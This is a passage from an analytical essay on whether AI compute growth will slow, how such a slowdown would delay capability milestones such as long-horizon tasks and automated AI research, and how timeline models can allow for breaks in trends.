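It isn't obvious why the delay is as long as five years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. The delay comes from repeated waiting. At 2.2× a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years, or 2.9 yearly rounds of investing and checking. If each tenfold increase adds $a$ years to the lead time, then after growth of $x$ orders of magnitude each round takes $1 + ax$ years. The total time is

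$$T = 2.9\left(x + \frac{a x^2}{2}\right).$$

With $x = 1.82$ and a start in September 2025, the formula gives dates close to the essay's own:

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Early 2031 | None |
| 4 months | Mid-2032 | 1.6 years |
| 8 months | Early 2034 | 3.2 years |
| 12 months | Late 2035 | 4.9 years |

The middle rows matter because the essay gives its main number as about a year in most places, but near the end it says the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months".

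Epoch AI lists other weaknesses in the argument for a slowdown. Investors might learn to predict returns from test results instead of waiting for a product to earn money. Developers can also build faster. xAI finished Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money to build. A government that treated AI as a wartime project could spend enough to avoid some of the delays, and robots might eventually speed up construction. The essay may also leave out some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers, which would make the slowdown worse.

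The assumption that matters most is that investors wait for each cluster to earn money before ordering the next. If they kept ordering on the old schedule instead, longer lead times would still delay each delivery, but the delays wouldn't accumulate. The trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about late 2032, 1.8 years late instead of 4.9.

So far investors have mostly not waited. Under the formula, OpenAI's compute investment would have grown 2.0× in the first year, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the previous year. Lenders arranged much of Anthropic's debt before its revenue took off.

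The lead times have held up better. Epoch AI now estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years, which is within the table's range. But the table lists renting as an option only for small amounts of compute, and in 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that rents a finished data center has almost no lead time, whatever the data center's size.

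This is evidence against the essay's forecast for the first year, but weaker evidence against its forecast for 2030. Leading developers could avoid waiting for new construction because other companies had already built more than they needed. That spare capacity runs out as the leaders' share of compute approaches 100%. After that, they would have to wait the full time it takes to build power plants and chip factories.

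### How much better can silicon get?

An H100 uses about 700 watts to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each. Physics sets a minimum for erasing one bit of information, which at room temperature is

$$kT \ln 2 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 200 million, but real chips can't get close to the minimum. One multiplication involves switching many transistors, each needs far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and moving data along wires uses energy as well.

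In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up these uses of energy for conventional silicon chips and estimated that the best possible chip would be about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023. If efficiency improves by 30% to 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in 16 to 20 years, between 2039 and 2044. The estimate assumes 4-bit arithmetic, so it already includes most of the possible gain from lower precision.

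Progress would probably slow well before the limit. Halving precision has supplied much of the recent improvement, and few halvings remain. The slowdown would be lasting, like the one in clock speeds, and it would make the power problem worse. If efficiency stopped improving, compute could grow only as fast as the electricity supply.

### Developers that slow down on purpose

Siegler (2026) observed in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that leading developers had released less at the frontier than usual that summer. There was no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet the strongest models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them.

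In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He had already delayed the company's next large training run by some weeks. He now proposed that developers should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and that the government should be able to block risky training.

Pacing AI development directly affects training runs but hardly affects chip purchases, because a developer that postpones a run can use the same chips to serve customers. Installed compute could therefore keep growing 2.5× a year even if the largest training runs stopped growing. A voluntary delay postpones growth once, but a legal waiting period for every generation of models would lower the growth rate for as long as the law was in force.

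### The case for growth until 2030

Customers currently want more AI than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) the world could serve was growing 3× to 4× a year, while demand was growing about 10×. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026 even though GPUs get faster every year, so the industry doesn't look overbuilt.

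Revenue has kept up with spending at the leading developers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. If sales keep tripling, developers can pay for much larger clusters without needing lenders to have more confidence in them than they do now.

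Before most of this growth happened, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) modeled three scenarios for investment in the hardware of the largest training cluster. In the middle scenario, investment keeps growing about 3× a year and reaches $200 billion in 2030, while training compute grows 4.6× a year. Investment reaches $1 trillion in the boom scenario and $30 billion in the pessimistic one, where progress is disappointing.

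The largest data center probably already holds roughly $30 billion of hardware, so the pessimistic case seems to underestimate what companies would build. It may still be right about training, since nobody has disclosed a training run that uses an entire site of that size.

Construction schedules also suggest that growth will continue for the next two years. A gigawatt site that opens in 2028 has to be under way now, and many such sites are. The most computing power at one site rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 1.5 million in November 2026, doubling slightly faster than every seven months.

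Even the optimists expect growth to slow after 2030. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, investment growth then falls from about 3× to 1.2× a year because of limits on power and chips. In its boom scenario, growth falls to 1.3× because of limits on power. Epoch had already lowered both scenarios after finding that they required an unreasonable amount of power in 2030. Forecasters mainly disagree about whether growth will slow in about 2028 or a few years later. The evidence for fast growth seems good through 2028 but much weaker for 2029 and 2030, when spending would have to reach several trillion dollars a year.

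### What the end of Dennard scaling does and doesn't teach

Clock speeds stopped rising more than twenty years ago and have not recovered, because no amount of money could change how heat affects electrons in a transistor. Most of the present limits on AI compute can be eased with money or policy. A company can pay more for turbines or outbid a phone maker for memory, and a government can issue permits faster. If a power shortage slows the growth of compute in 2029, growth could speed up again in 2032 when new plants open.

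Limits on spending can also arrive with less warning than physical limits. Engineers had listed leakage as a problem for years before it stopped clock speeds from rising, but a board of directors can cut next year's budget in an afternoon. Clock speeds also only leveled off after 2004, while chip buyers who lose confidence can buy much less than they did the year before.

Until 2004, clock speeds rose faster than smaller transistors alone would have allowed, because designers let chips run hotter and divided the work into shorter stages. Neither could go on forever. The growth of AI compute now relies on similarly limited methods. Companies are spending more than their operations earn, the leading developers are taking over other companies' chips, data centers are using memory that would otherwise go into phones, and training runs are getting longer. A chart of installed compute shows none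 of this, just as a chart of clock speeds in 2003 didn't show the coming slowdown. Charts of capital spending against cash flow, and of AI's share of the world's memory, are more useful.

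## How much would slower compute growth delay AI?

If the growth rate of compute halved, the remaining progress toward a given level of AI could take up to twice as long. This estimate comes from a simple model in which compute alone limits how fast researchers find better algorithms. A slowdown would cause a shorter delay if AI systems could do much of the research themselves, and evidence from 2026 suggests that they have started to.

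*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect the growth of AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years.

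### From compute to time horizon

Let $H$ be the time horizon, $C$ training compute, $A$ the multiplier for better algorithms and $X$ the compute that a developer spends on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

$$H = F(AC).$$

Write $g$ for the yearly growth in a quantity's logarithm. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A),$$

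where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%.

For algorithms they borrow a standard economic model of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda}.$$

More experiments bring faster progress, and a positive $\beta$ means that each proportional improvement takes more experiments than the last. Dividing by $A$ shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $X^\lambda / A^\beta$. If algorithms fall behind, this ratio rises and they speed up. If they get ahead, it falls and they slow down. The ratio is steady only when $\beta g_A = \lambda g_X$, so in the long run

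$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_X.$$

At recent growth rates, half of any gap closes within months. If a developer also divides its research compute between training and experiments in fixed shares, both grow at the same rate $g$, and

$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

Since time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates, $\gamma$ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

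Past data alone can't show that compute growth drives algorithmic progress, for the same reason they can't separate Wright's law from Moore's law. Any two exponential trends are linearly related on a log scale, whether or not one causes the other. The number of AI researchers also grew exponentially, so the same data would fit a model in which algorithmic progress depended only on researchers. The equation for algorithms attributes all progress to compute because it includes no other input.

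### From seven months to fourteen

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 0.454 and use 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. If compute grows 4× a year, algorithms improve by 4^0.95, or 3.7×, and effective compute grows about 15×. The horizon then grows by 15^0.454, or 3.4× a year, doubling every 6.8 months.

Halving the growth rate means halving its logarithm, so compute grows 2× a year instead of 4×. At that rate, algorithms improve 1.9× a year, effective compute grows 3.9× a year, and the horizon grows 1.85× a year, doubling every 13.6 months.

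How late a milestone arrives depends on how far off it was when the slowdown began. If the old trend would have reached it $T$ years after that point, and growth falls to a fraction $r$ of its old rate, the delay is

$$D = T\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right).$$

The table applies this to a developer whose compute has been growing 4× a year. If that slowed to 2.5×, the developer's compute would grow only as fast as chip sales do now. Flat spending would eventually slow it to 1.49× a year, the growth rate of price-performance.

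| New growth in compute | Fraction of old rate | Delay if 1 year off | Delay if 2 years off | Delay if 4 years off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 0.66 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 2× a year | 0.50 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1.49× a year | 0.29 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 9.9 years |

A slowdown in compute growth doesn't delay a milestone that AI reaches before the slowdown begins. Forecasters who expect the same compute growth can therefore predict very different delays if they disagree about how close the milestone is.

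### The test on Llama and Qwen

If $\gamma$ is constant, a graph of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained in much the same way. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred horizons for the Qwen models from other benchmarks.

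A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well. It explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text, which makes the large ones an inefficient use of compute. Correcting for that raised the figure to 95%. The slope implies that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

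This is reasonable evidence about $\gamma$, although it comes from only two model families and from models well behind the frontier. It does not measure $\lambda/\beta$, the link between experiments and algorithms, which accounts for almost half of the effect. If that link did not exist and algorithms kept improving at their old rate, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to about 9.5 months instead of 14.

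The assumption of fixed shares may already be wrong. The largest disclosed training run dates from July 2025, while developers' total compute has kept growing. Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix that this hardly matters if compute is divided between experiments and training in line with their returns, which here means a nearly even split. But another appendix assumes that training gets only a tenth. In that case, if training runs stopped growing and compute for experiments kept growing as before, total research compute would grow almost as fast as it did, but the horizon would grow only half as fast.

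### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To forecast its growth, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this forecast, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows. After 2030 it keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030.

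| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | About 7 years |

The delays are longer for later milestones in the table because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. Going from a horizon of a working week to a working month takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. The projection adds two years to that, which implies that horizons are by then growing at a little over a third of their old rate. This estimate is rough because the delays are rounded to whole years.

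The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let $\gamma$ fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly and the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. They describe this scenario as mainly illustrative. A slight bend in a line through 30 points moves the forecast by five years, so the forecast is not reliable for dates.

### If researchers matter as well as chips

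Another appendix adds research labour to the model. If $\alpha$ is labour's weight in algorithmic research and $g_L$ is the growth rate of labour, then

$$g_H = \gamma\left[g + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big((1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha\, g_L\big)\right].$$

Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.67 for $\alpha$ at OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6× a year. With these values, halving the growth of compute cuts growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the horizon doubles in just under 13 months. They conclude that including labour changes the result little.

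That is true of human staff, who multiply slowly. But a weight of two-thirds means that labour is the more important input to algorithms, and AI labour could grow much faster than 1.6× a year. With the same numbers, one can ask how fast it would have to grow to cancel out a slowdown:

| What happens to algorithms when compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
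| They depend only on compute | 14 months |
| They also depend on staff, who keep growing 1.6× a year | About 13 months |
| They keep improving at their old rate | About 9.5 months |
| They also depend on research labour, which grows 6.7× a year | 7 months |

Growth of 6.7× a year is impossible for human researchers but conceivable for a mixture of humans and AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A July note from METR (2026) suggests several reasons, including that AI code is wordy and that much of it does low-value jobs nobody would have bothered with before. METR also guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of research and development,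 because research also needs compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the best evidence so far on how much AI labour contributes. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, examining data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

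*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

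These figures warrant caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

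Still, the finding is hard to explain with a model in which only compute matters. In such a model, progress speeds up 1.9-fold only if research compute goes from growing 4× a year to growing about 14×. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about 4× a year, or roughly 6× in computing power because chips have improved. The company could have reached 14× for research only by taking a lot of compute away from customers or from training.

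### Labour or compute?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is where much of the speed-up came from. If AI lets researchers write experiments faster, a sensible company buys more compute to run them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

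$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

The formula matches METR's July guess, since 3.5^0.55 is 2.0. If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the logarithmic gain. Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportion gives 44% for AI labour itself and 36% for the additional compute.

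Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. If a chip shortage kept the company from getting that compute, labour contributed more than the argument implies.

A rough calculation nevertheless supports Tadepalli. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7× acceleration, which they stress is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute and training compute still grows 5× a year, algorithms, which had been improving 3× a year, would have to improve 2.7 times as fast in logarithmic terms to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this would require labor to be about six times as productive without extra research compute, or 2.7 times as productive if research compute rose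 in step with labor. The sixfold figure seems high, given that Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in productivity.

The lower estimate of the acceleration would also resolve the puzzle. If progress has sped up by 1.4× instead of 1.9×, AI labour needs to be only about 2.8 times as productive, with no additional compute.

The delay from slower compute growth depends more on how much AI labour can contribute with a fixed stock of chips than on how much it can contribute in total. Labour that doesn't need more chips would shorten the delay, but if AI researchers need more compute to test each new idea, a chip shortage would slow them down too.

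### Time horizons since the forecast

Nobody can yet check the central prediction that slower compute growth means slower progress, because the slowdown hasn't happened. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, which is consistent with the fast-growth part of its projection.

The forecast's starting point, though, looks out of date. Whitfill and colleagues assumed a constant seven-month doubling time, but Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to five months. Growth in the best scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that models trained to reason at length have improved two to three times as fast as other models, although the exact rate is uncertain and one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

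By early 2026, the longest horizon was about 12 hours, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. That is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so the figure is noisy. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI would reach one-month tasks around the spring of 2028, about a year ahead of the trend in the forecast. If it doubles every five months, AI would reach them around the autumn of 2027, and if every three and a half months, around the spring of 2027.

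If either of the faster trends holds, AI would be able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability before OpenAI's compute growth is projected to slow, so there would be no four-year delay. Harder milestones would still be delayed, but by less than forecast.

The faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons* considers whether it came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. That expansion could probably continue for little more than another year. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, and growth would then return to a seven-month doubling time. Developers would stay about two years ahead of the old trend, but further progress would depend on compute as it did before.

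### How the AI Futures Model treats compute

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a more detailed model that allows for both a slowdown in compute growth and a speed-up from AI research. The December 2025 version uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. It then simulates how quickly effective compute reaches that level.

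Compute limits both the size of training runs and the number of experiments researchers can run. Faster coding therefore helps less as a project runs short of compute for experiments. AI can also contribute "research taste", which means choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. If taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that this cannot happen. In other simulations, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers get more compute.

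The forecasts have moved by more than a year in both directions. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then. Eli Lifland's median was then mid-2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved another author's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

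The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the one who expected it soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

This came from a new estimate of how much AI speeds up AI progress, and had little to do with chip supply. In February, the AI Futures Project still expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and progress to slow with it, before counting any help from AI. Even with the most aggressive author's settings, the model's probability that AI would speed up progress by 1.7× or more in November 2026 had been less than 4%.

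Lifland and colleagues used one updating method that kept only the simulations matching the 1.7× figure, which gave a median of February 2027. But the matching simulations are few and unusual, and a simulation is more likely to match if AI labour happens to be very powerful in it. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2× in May made the dates later. If part of the 1.7× came from extra research compute, as Tadepalli argues, the filter selects the wrong simulations. The group's simpler methods don't depend on this filter and mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

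If AI research is automated in 2027, as forecast, a shortage of money or electricity in 2029 would come too late to delay it. The shortage could still limit what the automated researchers do next, since they would need compute for their experiments.

### Why a six-week delay costs only a few days

Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the group's model to estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

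The estimate is so small because only training stops. Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments, so they will have better methods when training begins in January. They will also have more chips by then.

A six-week stop in compute growth would set a developer back less in the long run than a lasting fall in the growth rate. At 4× a year, compute grows 17% in six weeks. A developer whose compute stopped growing for six weeks and then resumed its old pace would stay six weeks behind, with about 15% less compute than it would otherwise have had. If growth fell to 2× a year instead, the gap would be smaller at first, but it would reach the same size after 12 weeks and keep widening, to a factor of two after one year and eight after three.

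A delay at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. If a rival is a month behind, stopping the leader for a year delays the first dangerous system by about a month. A shortage of electricity or investment would slow all the companies.

Restrictions that apply to every new model have larger effects, as estimates from the same forecasting group show:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
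| One training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model may help with AI research | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Research on capabilities limited to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

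The waiting periods delay the later milestone more because the wait recurs with each generation. The total delay is still months rather than years, since researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months.

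The limit on research compute comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In the paper's illustrative breakdown, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% reduces the compute for this research by a factor of 4.3, about as much as a developer's compute now grows in a year. The estimated delay is also about a year, as one would expect from a single large cut followed by growth at the old rate. To delay AI by several years in this way, governments would have to keep tightening the limit, or compute growth itself would have to slow.

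## How should a timeline model allow for a break in the trend?

A timeline model can allow for a break by treating growth rates as uncertain and able to change. Cotra's biological anchors model instead used fixed values for how quickly compute gets cheaper and how quickly algorithms improve. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argued that this made the model overconfident and that these inputs should be distributions that change over time.

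To allow for a break in the trend, a timeline model must let the growth rate change partway through a simulation. If each simulation draws a rate from a distribution once and keeps it, the model accounts for uncertainty about the present rate, but none of its simulated futures contains a break.

Hobbhahn's own revision changed the model's values but kept them fixed. Hobbhahn assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5, which, with other changes, moved the median date from about 2052 to 2036. Hobbhahn also assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.8 years instead of 2.5, the only change that made the date later. In December 2023 Hobbhahn withdrew that change as probably wrong, because it relied on 32-bit arithmetic and AI developers had moved to lower precision. Epoch AI's latest data imply a halving about every 1.9 years, so the change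 had gone in the wrong direction.

### A fixed rate and a random walk

The methods are easiest to compare on one illustrative problem. Suppose that some level of AI needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than exists today, and that effective compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude, or 4×, a year. (It has recently grown much faster, at about 15×.)

If the growth rate is fixed, the wait is the gap divided by that rate, 4/0.6, or 6.7 years. Anyone can check this calculation, but it gives no range, so a forecaster can't tell an ordinary miss from a broken trend.

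A timeline model can give a range of dates by treating effective compute as a random walk with uncertain drift, using the formulas that Farmer and Lafond tested. Suppose volatility is 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which is half the growth rate and about the same ratio as for transistors. If the forecaster has six yearly changes to learn from, and we ignore autocorrelation, effective compute has a 10% chance of exceeding the requirement after 4.8 years, a 50% chance after 6.7 years and a 90% chance after 10 years.

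This range accounts for bad luck and for a poor estimate of the growth rate, but not for a change in the true rate. Good and bad years partly cancel out in a random walk, but after a lasting slowdown, growth in each later year tends to be below the old rate, so the shortfall keeps growing.

### A yearly chance that growth changes

Another approach is to give each future year some chance of a lasting change in the growth rate. Statisticians call this chance, expressed as a rate per year, a hazard. The forecaster also has to estimate how large the changes will be.

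Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, take both numbers from the past. If a record of $T$ time steps contains $S$ changes in growth, their forecasting program, Prophet, gives each future step a probability of $S/T$ of another. It draws the size of each change from a distribution whose average magnitude matches the past average,

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} |\delta_j|,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the $j$th change. Slowdowns and accelerations are equally likely. Taylor and Letham call it a fairly strong assumption that the future will resemble the past in this way, and don't expect the resulting ranges to contain the outcome exactly as often as they should. A record without any breaks is a particular problem, because the formula then makes future breaks impossible.

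Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, avoid this by starting with a prior belief about how long trends last and updating it. If $p$ is the probability that the present trend survives another year, the trend survives $h$ years with probability $p^h$. The longer the trend has already lasted, the higher their estimate of $p$. After a break, they draw the new trend from a distribution that reflects the earlier ones. In a test, their method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. But one interest-rate series is limited evidence for using the method on compute.

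In 2022 Epoch AI built a specific break into a projection of training compute. It assumed that compute, which had been doubling every six months since 2010, would eventually return to something closer to Moore's law, with a doubling about every 20 months. Three scenarios for how long developers could afford the faster pace put the return after roughly 8, 12 or 18 years, with weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. The growth rate moves gradually from fast to slow:

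$$g^* = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w}\; g_{\text{slow}}^{\,1-w}, \qquad w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2D^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of years from 2022 to the "reversion date". Epoch AI describes $w$ as one half on that date, but the formula gives 0.61, so the fast trend persists somewhat longer than the description suggests.

The median projection for 2030 was 10^28.67 FLOP, with a range from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47. The range extends almost two orders of magnitude below the median but only 0.8 above it, mainly because the model includes a slowdown and no acceleration.

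### A worked example (illustrative)

The earlier example had a gap of four orders of magnitude and growth of 0.6 a year. We now add a continuous hazard of 8% a year that growth falls to 0.2 and stays there. The number of years until the break is $s$.

1. The trend survives $s$ years with probability $e^{-0.08s}$. It survives the full 6.67 years with probability $e^{-0.533}$, or 59%, and AI then arrives on schedule.
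2. If the break comes earlier, effective compute has grown by $0.6s$ and has to cover the rest at 0.2 a year. The arrival time is
$$T = s + \frac{4-0.6s}{0.2} = 20 - 2s.$$
An immediate break means a wait of 20 years, and each year that the break holds off brings arrival two years closer.
3. More than half of the futures have no break in time to matter, so the median stays at 6.7 years.
4. The mean combines the two cases:
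$$0.587 \times 6.67 + \int_0^{6.67} (20-2s)\,0.08\,e^{-0.08s}\,ds = 3.9 + 5.8 = 9.7 \text{ years}.$$
5. The latest arrivals come from the earliest breaks. There is a 10% chance of a break within the first 1.32 years, so the 90th percentile is $20 - 2 \times 1.32$, or 17.4 years.

At a hazard of 12% a year, the chance of avoiding a break for 6.67 years is only 45%. A break occurs within 5.78 years in half of futures, which moves the median to just under 8.5 years. The median starts to move once the hazard passes 10.4% a year, because the chance of a break within 6.67 years is then above 50%. Below that rate, a forecast that gives only the median leaves out the risk of a break, even though the mean may be three years later.

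The long tail depends on the slowdown being permanent. Suppose growth returns to 0.6 after three years, as it might once new power plants open. The developer has then lost 1.2 orders of magnitude, which takes two years to make up. The 90th percentile falls from 17.4 years to 8.7. Since money or policy could ease most of the present limits on AI compute, the assumed length of the slowdown deserves as much attention as the hazard.

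The starting growth rate matters too. If effective compute grows 15× a year without a break, the wait is 3.4 years. With an 8% annual hazard of growth falling to a third of that rate, the chance of a break before arrival is 24% and the 90th percentile wait is 7.6 years.

### Adding a chance of faster growth

To include acceleration, add a second hazard that growth doubles to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. Only the first break counts. If it is an acceleration after $s$ years, the arrival time is

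$$T = s + \frac{4-0.6s}{1.2} = 3.33 + 0.5s.$$

| Hazard of slowdown | Hazard of acceleration | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 8% | None | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| 12% | None | 6.7 | 8.4 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
| 8% | 4% | 4.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 17.3 |
| 8% | 8% | 4.0 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

The chance of acceleration mostly changes the early end of the range. Even when acceleration is as likely as a slowdown, the mean stays well above 6.7 years, because doubling the growth rate can shorten the timeline by at most 3.3 years, while cutting the rate to a third can lengthen it by 13.3. If the growth rate tripled instead of doubling, the mean would still be 8.4 years.

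The median can be sensitive to a small chance of acceleration. With a 12% hazard of a slowdown, adding a 4% hazard of acceleration lowers the median from 8.4 years to 6.7, because progress speeds up in some futures before it would have slowed down. Someone who models only slowdowns could therefore put the median almost two years too late.

### Separate models of spending, chips and algorithms

A component model forecasts spending, price-performance, the share of compute that goes to training, and algorithms separately, then adds their logarithmic growth rates:

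$$g = g_S + g_P + g_F + g_A.$$

A halt in spending growth would delay the forecast more than a halt in price-performance improvement. At the growth rates since 2020, spending accounts for 46% of the growth in effective compute and price-performance for 13%. If price-performance stopped improving and nothing else changed, the remaining wait would lengthen by about 15%, compared with about 85% if only spending stopped growing.

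The uncertainty in the total depends on whether the components miss together. If component $i$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ and components $i$ and $j$ have a correlation of $\rho_{ij}$, the variance of $g$ is

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j.$$

Suppose the 0.6 in the example is the sum of three components, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If their errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the 90th percentile for arrival is 10.6 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.24 and the 90th percentile to 14 years.

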